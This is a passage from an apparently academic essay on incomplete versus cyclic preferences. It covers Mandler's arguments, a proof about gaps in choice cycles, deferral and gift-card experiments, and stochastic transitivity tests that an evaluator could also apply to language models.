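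A third difference concerns trades. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, defines the two relations so that an agent can swap options it is indifferent between without ending up with something worse, but may be harmed by swapping options it can't rank. An agent that gives up A+ for B and then B for A has lost the improvement, though it never accepted an option it considered worse than the one it held. Mandler adds that behaviour in one-off choices can't distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

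In a later chapter, *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), Mandler counts an agent as indifferent between two options when the agent prefers the same things to both and ranks the same things below both. Indifference in Thornley's sense also meets this condition.

Mandler has an empirical reason for using the stricter definition. People often say they don't mind which option they get, as when Jamie and Pat each tell the other to choose a film because they are indifferent. But true indifference should be rare in the standard model of a consumer. For someone who always wants more of two goods, the combinations exactly as good as a given one form a thin curve, and any small increase in either good leaves the curve. Mandler concludes that people often can't rank their options, since gaps in their preferences, unlike ties, can cover a wide area around each option. This argument assumes that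 options can vary continuously, so it is weaker for a short list of quite separate options, some of which could be exactly tied.

### Mandler's argument that intransitive choice can be rational

In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), as in a 2001 essay, Mandler distinguishes two things economists call "preference", a judgement about what is better for the agent and a disposition to choose. A rational agent may lack some of these judgements, so rationality does not require preferences in the first sense to be complete. We can guarantee that preferences in the second sense are complete by making the agent choose, but we then lose the reason for expecting them to be transitive.

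*Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post about the 2001 essay, describes a thought experiment in which people get an electric shock if they refuse to choose. They will then choose something from every pair, so their choices are complete even if they have no view about which option in a pair is better.

Suppose we make an agent choose from each pair among A, A+ and B:

- Between A and B, it has no preference and arbitrarily picks A.
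- Between B and A+, it has no preference and arbitrarily picks B.
- Between A+ and A, it prefers A+ and picks it.

The agent's choices form a circle, with A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. It has only one strict preference, and it never took an option it considered worse than the alternative. It seems to have a strict cycle if we treat each choice as a preference.

The blog post gives a more concrete version. A woman always chooses a scooter over a car because she thinks the scooter is more comfortable and better for the environment. She can't decide how to weigh the bike's environmental advantage against the comfort of the scooter or the car. If she inherits a scooter, she may keep it instead of selling it to buy a bike. In another city, with the same amount of money, she may buy a bike instead of a scooter. She may also choose a car over a bike in some circumstances. Her recorded choices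 could then form a cycle, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

In another chapter of the 2025 book, *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler argues that such an agent can protect itself by keeping what it has unless it is offered something it definitely prefers. An agent that holds A+ would refuse B, so it can't drift from A+ to B to A. If it starts with A, it refuses B but accepts A+. If it starts with B, it refuses A+. These recorded choices form the same circle as before, even though the agent followed a sensible rule throughout.

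Behavioural economists call the tendency to keep what one has "status quo bias", and usually treat it as an anomaly. Mandler thinks we should expect it from rational agents with incomplete preferences. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a psychology paper, similarly gives a rational analysis of status quo maintenance and several other apparent anomalies.

An economist who equates preference with choice could answer that the agent's preferences are intransitive by definition. Mandler can accept this definition, but under it the usual reason for calling intransitivity irrational no longer applies, because the agent is never worse off. Another answer is that the agent's preferences depend on what it already owns. Mandler objects that if we can assume a new preference for every decision, we can explain anything. He would rather explain all the agent's choices with one set of judgements.

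Mandler assumes that an agent's judgements about what is better are transitive, and he thinks this transitivity serves the agent's interests, so this argument does not defend cyclic preferences. He and Temkin may both refuse to call a circle of choices irrational, but Temkin would accept that the circle could reflect real preferences, whereas Mandler attributes it to a lack of preferences.

### How many gaps a circle needs

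Each choice in a circle is a leg, and a leg is firm if the agent strictly prefers the option it took. In the circle of A, B and A+, only one leg is firm and the other two are gaps.

Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive, though possibly incomplete, and the agent never takes an option when it prefers the alternative. Then any circle in its choices that contains a firm leg must also contain at least two gaps.

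To prove this, suppose first that the circle has no gaps. Then, on every leg, the agent considers the option it took at least as good as the one it rejected. Let the firm leg be the choice of X over Y. Along the rest of the circle, from Y back to X, each option is at least as good as the next, so by transitivity Y is at least as good as X. But the agent strictly prefers X to Y, which is a contradiction.

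Now suppose the circle has exactly one gap, where the agent took P over Q. The other legs lead from Q back to P, and on each of them the option taken is at least as good as the option rejected. By transitivity, Q is at least as good as P, so the agent can compare them and the leg was not a gap. Since the circle can't have zero gaps either, it must have at least two.

A circle of three options has only three legs, so at most one of them can be firm if the agent's preferences are transitive.

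| Firm legs in a three-option circle | What follows if the agent never takes an option it disprefers |
|---|---|
| None | Its preferences may be transitive, with ties or gaps |
| One | Its preferences may be transitive, with gaps on the other two legs |
| Two | Its strict preferences are not transitive |
| Three | Its preferences form a strict cycle |

Relabelling gaps as indifference changes only the second row of this table, where a critic would say the agent has intransitive ties. If an agent has firm preferences for X over Y and Y over Z, even quasi-transitivity requires it to prefer X to Z. An agent that chooses Z over X must either lack that preference or act against it.

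The undecided laptop shopper reliably takes the excellent laptop over the good one and the good one over the basic one, but she is unsettled between the excellent and the basic. Her three choices form a cycle if she happens to pick the basic laptop over the excellent one, and look like a perfect ranking if she happens to pick the excellent one. Her strict preferences are intransitive in both cases, so an evaluator doesn't need to observe a cycle, only to establish that she has the two reliable preferences and is unsettled about the third pair.

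A longer cycle can have many firm legs without any failure of transitivity. In the earlier example, the options were a singing career at a lower or higher salary (S1 or S2) and a law career at a lower or higher salary (L1 or L2). An agent could choose S2 over S1 by preference, S1 over L2 arbitrarily, L2 over L1 by preference, and L1 over S2 arbitrarily. Half of these legs are firm. If each career came with 100 different salaries, the same kind of cycle would have 198 firm legs and still only two arbitrary ones. The number of arbitrary legs therefore matters more than the proportion of firm ones.

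The result also depends on the agent not making mistakes. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, but chooses Z over X by mistake, we will record a cycle in which two of the three choices reflect firm preferences. Asking it to choose between X and Z again would usually reveal the error.

### Circles in shopping data

Economists sometimes infer strict preferences from single purchases, using prices instead of repeated choices. Aguiar and colleagues give an example with three goods, in which a consumer makes these purchases on three occasions:

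| Occasion | Prices of the three goods | Bundle bought | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 5 | x¹ = (4, 1, 1) | 22 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 1 | x² = (1, 4, 1) | 22 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 4 | x³ = (1, 1, 4) | 22 |

On the first occasion, x² would have cost only 13, so the consumer could have bought it and spent the remaining 9 on 0.9 more units of each good. Economists assume that she prefers more of everything and conclude that she strictly prefers x¹ to x². By the same reasoning, she strictly prefers x² to x³ and x³ to x¹, so the data seem to show a strict cycle.

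The conclusion doesn't follow if she has preference gaps. Suppose she prefers one bundle to another only if it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. She then has no preference between x¹ and x², and a mild sweetening of x², such as 0.9 more units of each good, doesn't create one, because x¹ still has more of the first good. She spent her whole budget each time, so she could not have afforded a bundle she preferred to the one she bought. All three legs of the cycle are gaps, and her preferences are transitive.

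Aguiar and colleagues list indecision as one possible cause of cyclic choices, along with imprecise assessment of the bundles and conflicts between members of a household. Choices that no utility function can fit are common in such data. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. Only 20 of the 154 participants chose in a way perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function.

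We should not attribute all these failures to gaps. A consumer with the preferences just described could spend her whole budget on any bundle without contradicting them, so the gap explanation fits almost any set of purchases. Some evidence also suggests that people's choices are more systematic than arbitrary picks. Aguiar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a significant fraction of people never reversed themselves between two options but did produce longer cycles. Someone who picked at random whenever she was undecided should also reverse herself on single pairs. People with real cyclic preferences would not, and neither would people who resolved their indecision by a fixed habit.

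### Why fixed habits make circles look stable

If an agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, its choices will only sometimes form a cycle. With A, B and A+, a cycle appears only if the agent picks A over B and B over A+, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, its choices fit a complete ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that various random procedures produce transitive choices among three options with fairly high probability. They warn that a small number of cycles does not prove that someone has fixed transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

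A habit can produce the same cycle every time. Suppose an agent takes the first option listed whenever it has no preference, and an evaluator always lists A before B and B before A+. The agent will choose A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A in every round. After 100 rounds, the evaluator will have 300 consistent choices that look like strong evidence of a strict cycle.

Reversing the order of each pair would break the cycle. The agent would then choose B over A and A+ over B, while still choosing A+ over A, which fits a ranking of A+ first, B second and A third. If the evaluator pooled the answers from both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, B would tie with both A and A+.

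Other habits produce a cycle regardless of the order in which the options are listed. Suppose the customer from the ice cream example takes the option with the shorter name whenever she is torn. She will choose "mint" over "pistachio" and "pistachio" over "mint with chocolate chips". She also prefers mint with chips to plain mint, so her choices form a cycle whichever flavour comes first on the menu. But if the menu lists pistachio as "ice cream with the flavour of pistachio", she will choose both kinds of mint over it and the cycle will disappear.

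*Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) studies a general procedure in which an agent uses one criterion to shortlist its options, then a second to choose from the shortlist. The paper shows that this procedure can produce pairwise cycles even though the agent always follows the same two steps.

For example, suppose the agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. It first removes any option that it considers worse than another on offer, then takes whichever remaining option comes earliest in the stored list A, B, A+. Given A and A+, it removes A and takes A+. Given A and B, it removes neither and takes A. Given B and A+, it removes neither and takes B. The preference and the list are each free of cycles, but the choices form one because the agent uses the list only when it has no preference.

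People may also stick to arbitrary choices. *Choices without preferences* discusses "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant influence affects someone's first valuation and her later valuations are consistent with that first one. This consistency doesn't show that she had a settled preference before the first valuation.

Fixed habits complicate the behavioural definition of preference, on which an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two. An agent that favours the first option listed doesn't reliably choose A over B, because its choice changes when we reverse the order. The same is true of the customer who favours short names, provided we count different names for the same ice cream as the same option. But if the agent with the stored list has a list that refers to the outcomes themselves, it will choose A over B in any order and under any description.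 By the behavioural definition, that agent prefers A to B and has a strict cycle, even though its own first step never ranked A above B.

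## Tests that separate gaps from cycles

An agent that uses a stored list to choose between options it cannot rank will produce the same circle of choices however often an evaluator repeats the questions. To find out whether the circle comes from preference gaps or from cyclic preferences, she needs different tests, such as letting the agent decline to choose, changing the options slightly, charging for swaps, offering three options at once, or asking which options in a menu are acceptable. She first has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

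### Fixing what counts as the same outcome

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a traveller called Maurice. Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle.

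Maurice could reply that his preferences are not cyclic because he regards staying at home as two different outcomes, restful if the alternative was Rome and cowardly if it was the mountains. He then ranks a restful stay at home first, followed by Rome, the mountains and a cowardly stay at home.

The reply is reasonable in Maurice's case, but as with the lottery tickets in the previous section, it needs a limit. Without one, any pattern of choices would be compatible with transitivity.

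Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice probably qualifies as a difference, but an option's position on a list does not. This rule requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which an evaluator who wants to describe an agent's behaviour may not want to make. She can instead write down which differences will count before she collects any choices. If someone later proposes another difference to explain away a cycle, she can test it on new choices. For example, if Maurice minds being a coward, he should also give something up to avoid cowardice when he isn't planning a holiday.

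Finer descriptions also make completeness harder to test. Completeness now requires Maurice to compare a restful stay at home with a cowardly one, but nobody can offer him that choice, because whether staying home is restful or cowardly depends on what else he was offered.

### Why one forced choice per pair is not enough

Suppose the evaluator has fixed the outcomes and asks the AI for one choice from each pair among A, A+ and B. The conclusions she can draw depend on what she takes a choice to show.

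An evaluator might assume that the agent always takes an option it considers at least as good as everything else on offer, and that it would also have taken any other such option. A circle of single choices then rules out transitive preferences, whether complete or incomplete. If the choices don't form a circle, a complete ranking fits them, so they give no evidence of a gap. *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Freer and Martinelli, 2021) attributes the general result to Christopher Chambers and coauthors, who showed in 2014 that completeness adds no empirical content once we require transitivity. Whenever incomplete, transitive preferences explain an agent's choices under these assumptions, we can fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting any of the choices.

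The result assumes that the agent always chooses and can compare what it takes with everything it rejects. It also covers transitivity alone. Some theories add requirements, such as that doubling the size of two bundles never changes which one the agent prefers. For those theories, Freer and Martinelli need extra assumptions about the theory and the data to show that completeness makes no difference.

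The evaluator might instead assume only that the agent never takes an option when it prefers another available one. No forced choice can then be evidence against gaps, because an agent with no preferences at all could have made any of them. Freer and Martinelli note that under this weaker assumption, a theory has no empirical content unless it explicitly assumes completeness.

The same problem affects shopping data. Dembo and colleagues point out that when people divide a budget among three goods instead of two, their choices can form longer circles without any direct reversal between two bundles. They think this lets a researcher separate incompleteness from intransitivity. But the consumer in the previous section who bought x¹, x² and x³ produced such a circle, and all three of its comparisons were gaps. The separation works only if each purchase shows that the consumer considered her bundle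 at least as good as the others she could afford.

### Letting the agent defer or accept either option

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". If they were right, we can remove many apparent cycles by not forcing the choice. The subject might then pick neither option, as the economist Thomas Schelling did in a well-known story. He went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

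If an agent has gaps between B and the other two options, it should take A+ over A and defer on both pairs that include B. An agent with a strict cycle has a preference in every pair, so it has no reason to defer. The agent with the stored list should also behave differently when it can defer, because it consults the list only when it has to choose and has no preference.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested the idea on people at the University of St Andrews. They offered participants all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in brand and features. One group had to choose a headset from each menu. The other group could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

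At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Those who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds lost £4 and £6, so deferring cost less than guessing and switching later.

After exclusions, 128 people had to choose and 154 were free to defer. About a third of those free to defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus. The table shows how many participants never contradicted themselves in the choices they made, either directly or through a longer cycle. It also shows the figures for the least and most indecisive thirds, as measured by a personality questionnaire.

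| Participants | Consistent when forced to choose | Consistent when free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% (73 of 128) | 71% (109 of 154) |
| Least indecisive third | 70% (28 of 40) | 72% (41 of 57) |
| Most indecisive third | 47% (23 of 49) | 78% (38 of 49) |

Forcing the choice had little effect on decisive people and a large effect on indecisive ones, as we would expect if the contradictions came from gaps. But someone who defers often makes fewer choices, so she has fewer chances to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating random choices for each participant, using only the menus on which that participant had made a choice. About 10% of the simulated choosers in the free group were consistent by luck, compared with almost none in the forced group. Subtracting these rates from the shares of real participants who were consistent leaves 61% for the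 free group and 57% for the forced group, so most of the difference between the groups disappears.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also asked whether incomplete preferences could explain when people deferred. In the model they used, a person chooses from a menu only if one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defers. One participant chose headset v over w and y, chose z over w and y, and deferred when offered either v and z or all four. This fits someone who prefers both v and z to w and y and has a gap between v and z.

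The model fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% of the 54 people who deferred, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. The 81% is less impressive because a complete ranking never predicts deferral, so every deferral counts as a mistake against it. The perfect fits are better evidence, since they require a person's choices and deferrals to follow from a single set of transitive preferences.

People also defer for reasons unrelated to gaps. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, where there was nothing to compare and deferring could only cost money. Still, 58 people deferred on at least one of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis, which left 86 in that experiment's free group.

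Other people may defer because they want more information. Amartya Sen called incompleteness "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Participants in the first experiment could try the headsets before their final choice, while those in the second learned nothing new. The two groups deferred about equally often, which suggests curiosity about the headsets was not the main reason they deferred.

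The evaluator can let the agent answer "either" instead of deferring. This answer is harder to interpret, because the agent might give it when it has a tie, a gap, or a liking for leaving things to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which people could choose one of two gambles or leave the choice to a random device. Half of them used the device more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat users would never pay a small amount to use it, while about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl interpreted never paying as a sign of incomplete preferences and always paying as a sign of a taste for randomising.

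In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate several explanations of why people mix their choices. Incomplete preferences accounted for only a small proportion of the cases. Most of the mixing fitted stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary at random. An evaluator who counts every "either" response as a gap will therefore probably overcount gaps.

### Sweetening and souring each leg

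Suppose an agent has chosen A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. For each pair, the evaluator can slightly improve the option the agent rejected and offer the pair again several times. She can then restore that option and slightly worsen the one the agent chose.

If the agent firmly prefers the option it chose, neither change should matter much. If the options are tied, the agent should start choosing reliably, and if there is a gap, it should remain unsettled. When the agent's preferences are transitive and one leg of a circle is firm, at least two other legs must be gaps. Two firm legs out of three therefore show that the preferences are intransitive, and the evaluator can stop testing.

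The size of the change can also help estimate how wide a gap is. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer gave people a list of choices between a fixed lottery and a sum of money that rose in small steps. On each line, participants could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. The range of sums over which they were unsure gives this estimate. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that participants had no financial reason to report the range accurately, because their payment depended only on the single line they gave as their best estimate of where their preference switched.

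Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer combined sweetening with deferral. Their participants could commit to a lottery with a small bonus, commit to a sum of cash with a small bonus, or wait a week and then choose between the two without a bonus. Someone who considers one option at least as good as the other should commit to it and take the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore treated waiting as a sign that the person could not compare the two. However, a person with complete preferences may also wait because she expects to learn something during the week or to change her mind.

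Sweetening works only if the agent agrees that the change is an improvement, so the evaluator should first check that the agent reliably chooses A+ over A. She also needs to vary the order and wording of the options. An agent that always chooses the first option listed will ignore a mild improvement to the second, and its arbitrary choices will look like firm preferences.

### Charging a small price for each swap

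The evaluator can also give the agent one option and offer to exchange it for another at a small price. An agent should pay only if it prefers the new option by more than the price is worth to it. This test is a kind of souring, except that the agent can refuse and keep what it has.

An agent with preference gaps between B and both A and A+ will pay to exchange A for A+ and refuse every other swap. An agent with a strict cycle will pay to exchange A for A+, A+ for B, and B for A, as long as each preference is strong enough to justify the price. It will end up with A again after paying three times. An agent with a complete ranking will pay to exchange an option for a higher-ranked one and stop once it holds the highest.

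A refusal is weaker evidence than a payment. The agent may have a preference too slight to be worth the price, or it may tend to keep what it has. The evaluator can check for a slight preference by lowering the price. She can check for inertia by including swaps to an obviously better option, which an agent with a gap should accept and an inert one may refuse. The price must also be something the agent would mind giving up, which she can't assume if she is testing a language model with imaginary money.

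Whether willingness to pay indicates a gap depends on what the payment is for. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred a gap when people gave up a bonus to postpone a choice, while Cettolin and Riedl inferred one when people would not pay to have the choice made at random. These inferences are compatible. Someone who postpones keeps the decision and may resolve it later. A random device decides for her, and if she can't compare the options, she has no clear reason to pay for that instead of choosing arbitrarily herself.

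### Offering all three options at once

Offering the agent all the options at once can separate a gap from a cycle when pairwise choices don't. As in the holiday example from Schenone, an agent that prefers A+ to A but is unsettled about how B compares with either should sometimes take A+, sometimes take B and never take A. A+ and B are undominated, meaning that the agent prefers no other available option to them. In a strict cycle, the agent prefers some other option to each one, so none is undominated.

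If the evaluator forces an agent with a strict cycle to choose from A, A+ and B, it must take an option that it reliably rejects in some pair. For example, it might take A+, which it rejects when the only alternative is B. An agent with gaps can avoid this. It reliably rejects A when the alternative is A+, and it also rejects A when all three options are available.

The evaluator should force a choice in this test. An agent that defers whenever no option is at least as good as all the others will decline to choose from the set of three, even though two of the options are undominated. An agent with a strict cycle might also decline, and the evaluator then could not tell which kind of agent she was testing.

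The third option can also change how the agent sees the other two. Luce and Raiffa described a diner who chooses chicken over steak tartare, but takes the steak tartare when frog legs are also on the menu, because a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good kitchen. He takes a dish he rejected when it was one of two, although his preferences contain no cycle. Schenone therefore separates two questions that economists usually test together: whether an agent's choices between pairs are transitive, and whether its choices from larger menus follow from those pairs. The diner fails only the second requirement. The evaluator can guard against this kind of reversal by telling the agent in advance everything that the third option might reveal.

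### Checking whether two options are interchangeable

An agent that considers two options equally good should treat them as interchangeable in every menu. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok used this idea in 2006 to distinguish indifference from indecision. They assumed that the agent accepts every undominated option in a menu and that an observer can see all the options it accepts. Under their rule, the agent can be indifferent between two options only if it accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available (as summarised in Gerasimou, 2021, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*).

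The agent in our example accepts both A and B when they are the only options. When A+ is added, it accepts A+ and B but rejects A. Because it now treats A and B differently, it was not indifferent between them.

The other gap is harder to detect, because the agent accepts both A+ and B whenever they appear together. The evaluator can test for it by substituting one for the other as the alternative to A. The agent rejects A when the alternative is A+ but accepts A when the alternative is B, so A+ and B are not interchangeable either.

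Eliaz and Ok's distinction requires that, for any two options the agent can't compare, there is a third that it ranks above or below one of them but can't compare with the other. The third option is then a sweetening or souring that leaves the lack of preference in place, as Thornley's definition of a gap requires. The pair A and B meets the condition because of A+, and the pair A+ and B meets it because of A.

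Gerasimou points out that this test is not robust. If we redescribe all of an agent's ties as gaps, the undominated options in each menu stay the same, and so do the agent's choices. Allowing deferral solves the problem if the agent chooses only when some option is at least as good as all the rest. It then accepts both options when they are tied and declines to choose when it can't compare them.

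Gerasimou ran an experiment with this in mind. The 273 participants whose data he analysed saw 50 menus of two to four options, each option being a pair of £10 gift cards. They could select as many options as they liked. One group had to select at least one option from every menu, while the other could defer for 30p. The computer later drew one menu for payment. Participants who had selected everything in that menu received one of the options at random. Those who had selected only some made a final choice from it, and lost half of a £2.40 cash payment if they switched to an option they had not selected.

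Of the 135 people who were free to defer, 17 made choices that perfectly fitted a complete ranking with ties allowed, compared with 5 of the 138 who had to choose. Fourteen of the 17 had deferred at least once, which left them with fewer choices that could conflict. But this can't easily explain the difference, because simulated people choosing at random from the same menus were almost never perfectly consistent.

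Gerasimou then compared each person's selections and deferrals with one model of a complete ranking and two of incomplete preferences. A complete ranking was the best match for 34% of participants and incomplete preferences for 22%, counting a match only when the person's behaviour came within 10% of a perfect fit. Nearly two thirds of those with incomplete preferences showed both ties and gaps. The other 44% did not fit any of the three models that closely.

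The experiment also shows how "either" can hide a gap. People who had to choose selected everything on 8.5% of menus, compared with 6.9% for people who could defer. Some of the people who had to choose may have selected everything because they couldn't decide. To distinguish ties from gaps, an evaluator should therefore let the agent decline as well as answer "either".

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that three studies found more consistent choices when people could defer. Two are *Choice, deferral, and consistency* and Gerasimou's experiment. The third, by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, tested this less directly, and Gerasimou took part in the other two, both at St Andrews, so more independent evidence would be useful. In an additional experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people in Alicante chose between pairs of lotteries. It found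 no significant overall difference in consistency, although people who deferred were more consistent than the rest.

### Five choosers compared

Five quite different agents could produce the circle of A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A:

- **A noisy utility maximiser** ranks A+ first, A second and B third, and chose B over A+ by mistake.
- **A threshold chooser** has one utility function but notices only large differences, such as the one between A and A+.
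- **A gap agent** prefers A+ to A and can't compare B with either.
- **A switcher** always has a complete ranking, but sometimes it ranks A+ first, A second and B third, and at other times B first, A+ second and A third.
- **A true cycler** prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A.

The table shows what each should do in the five tests, ignoring occasional mistakes. The last row gives the main weakness of each test.

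| Chooser | May defer or answer "either" | Mild sweetening and souring | Small price for each swap | All three at once | Interchangeable options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy utility maximiser | Chooses from every pair | All legs stay firm | Pays to move up to A+, then stops | Takes A+ | None |
| Threshold chooser | Answers "either" on pairs with B | Pairs with B may stay unsettled, but not over two noticeable improvements | Pays only to exchange A for A+ | Takes A+ or B | None; accepts A beside B, but not once A+ is added |
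| Gap agent | Defers on pairs with B | Pairs with B can stay unsettled over many noticeable improvements | Pays only to exchange A for A+ | Takes A+ or B | None; accepts A beside B, but not once A+ is added |
| Switcher | Chooses from every pair, but not always the same way | Pairs with B stay unsettled | Pays to exchange A for A+, and at different times pays to swap B in both directions | Takes A+ or B | None; may take A over B, but never once A+ is added |
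| True cycler | Chooses from every pair | All legs stay firm | Pays on every leg, always in the same direction | Takes an option it rejects in some pair | None; rejects its choice from the three in some pair |
| Main weakness | Caution, curiosity or a trained refusal can cause deferral | A fixed habit can look like a firm preference | Inertia or too high a price can look like a gap | The third option may carry information | Relabelling ties as gaps leaves undominated choices unchanged |

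The interchangeability test separates the five agents so poorly because none of them has an exact tie. It does show whether an agent stops accepting an option when the menu grows or when it shrinks. The gap agent stops accepting A when A+ is added to A and B. The true cycler accepts some option from the set of three but rejects it when only one particular rival remains.

The switcher is the easiest to confuse with the gap agent, since both are unsettled about B and both take A+ or B from the set of three. They behave differently when they can defer and when swaps cost something, because the switcher always has a preference at the moment it chooses. How often the switcher picks each option may also help tell them apart.

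Deferral is also the test that training is most likely to distort. A language model trained to decline certain comparisons could defer on a pair where it has a firm preference, and one trained always to answer would choose even where it has a gap. To check for a trained refusal, the evaluator can remove the option to defer and offer the same pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with different wording. If the model's choices vary, a gap is a plausible explanation. If it takes the same option every time, either the refusal hid a preference or the model is following a fixed habit.

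## Telling gaps from cycles when choices are random

An evaluator can offer an agent the same pair many times and measure the rate p(X, Y), the share of offers on which it picks X over Y. Gap agents, noisy utility maximisers, switchers and cyclers that make mistakes all vary their picks, so she can infer little from a single circle of choices. She can infer more from the rates, because some sets of rates are possible for only some kinds of agent.

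### Three conditions on choice rates

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if an agent picks X over Y more than half the time, and Y over Z more than half the time, it also picks X over Z more than half the time. This condition tests whether the agent has one ranking without ties and makes mistakes on fewer than half the offers of any pair, because the majority choices of such an agent match its ranking.

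Strong stochastic transitivity also constrains the size of the rates. If X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70% and 80%, for example, X must beat Z at least 80% of the time. This condition tests whether the options lie on a single scale and the agent's choice rates depend only on the distance between them. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the distance from X to Z on such a scale is at least as large as the distance from either to Y.

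The triangle condition, p(X, Y) + p(Y, Z) + p(Z, X) ≤ 2, tests the random-ordering model, in which the agent draws one complete, transitive ranking at random for each choice. A ranking can put X above Y, Y above Z, or Z above X, but it can do at most two of these at once, because all three would form a circle. The sum of the three rates is the average number of these orderings that the agent's rankings contain, so it can't exceed two. Regenwetter and colleagues note that with up to five options, any rates that meet this condition for every set of three could have come from some mixture of rankings. With six or more, there are further conditions.

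Some versions of the weak condition use "at least half" throughout, including the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). A gap agent that splits evenly fails this version, because it picks A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, but never picks A over A+. This wording treats an even split as a tie, so it builds in the critic's view that gaps are really intransitive indifference. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses "more than half", which leaves the question open. "At least half" is right for the strong condition, because on a single scale with equal noise an even split does mean equal scores.

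### Two models called "random utility"

Researchers use "random utility model" for two kinds of model that make different predictions. Chawla and colleagues use it for models that give each option a fixed score, add independent noise of the same size to each, and pick the option with the higher total. The chance of picking X over Y then depends only on the difference between their scores, so the strong condition holds. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for one in which the utilities can vary together in any way that avoids ties. This is the random-ordering model, which implies neither the strong condition nor the weak one.

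*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses the term for the step in which a language model turns its scores for possible next words into probabilities. This step is equivalent to adding independent noise from the same distribution to each score and picking the word with the highest result. But the model computes new scores for every prompt, so an option can have one score when paired with X and another when paired with Y. The equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's choices across different pairs meet any of the three conditions.

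The words "independent" and "equal" both matter. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that the weak condition holds when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Independence alone isn't enough. Suppose X is equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 9 to the agent at the moment of choice, Y to be worth 1, 6 or 8, and Z to be worth 3, 5 or 7. X beats Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five.

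If the noise in each option's utility is independent and follows a bell curve, choices always satisfy the weak condition, but they can fail the strong one when some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, A+ and B have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 10. B then beats A+ 54% of the time and A+ beats A 99% of the time, but B beats A only 58% of the time, well below the 99% that the strong condition requires. Chawla and colleagues treat the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted as having equal noise, but that model gives each option its own standard deviation, so a failure of the strong condition doesn't refute it.

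### The rates of four choosers

The table applies the conditions to four agents. For the gap agent, X is A+, Y is A and Z is B.

| Chooser | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X | Weak condition | Strong condition | Triangle sum (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes | Fails by 0.5 | 2 |
| Noisy utility maximiser | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | Passes | Passes | 1.56 |
| Switcher between XYZ, YZX and ZXY | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Fails | Fails by 1/3 | 2 |
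| True cycler with occasional mistakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Fails | Fails by 0.8 | 2.7 |

The gap agent always picks A+ over A and splits evenly between A and B. If its choices fit a single scale, A and B would have equal scores, so it would also always pick A+ over B. It does so only half the time, which is the shortfall of 0.5.

The noisy utility maximiser follows a Bradley–Terry model. It picks X over Y with odds of 7 to 3, and Y over Z with the same odds. Multiplying these gives odds of 49 to 9 for X over Z, or about 84%, which is well above 70%.

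The switcher is equally likely to use each of its three rankings, XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X is above Y in XYZ and ZXY, Y is above Z in XYZ and YZX, and Z is above X in YZX and ZXY. The switcher therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time each, so its majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in majority voting.

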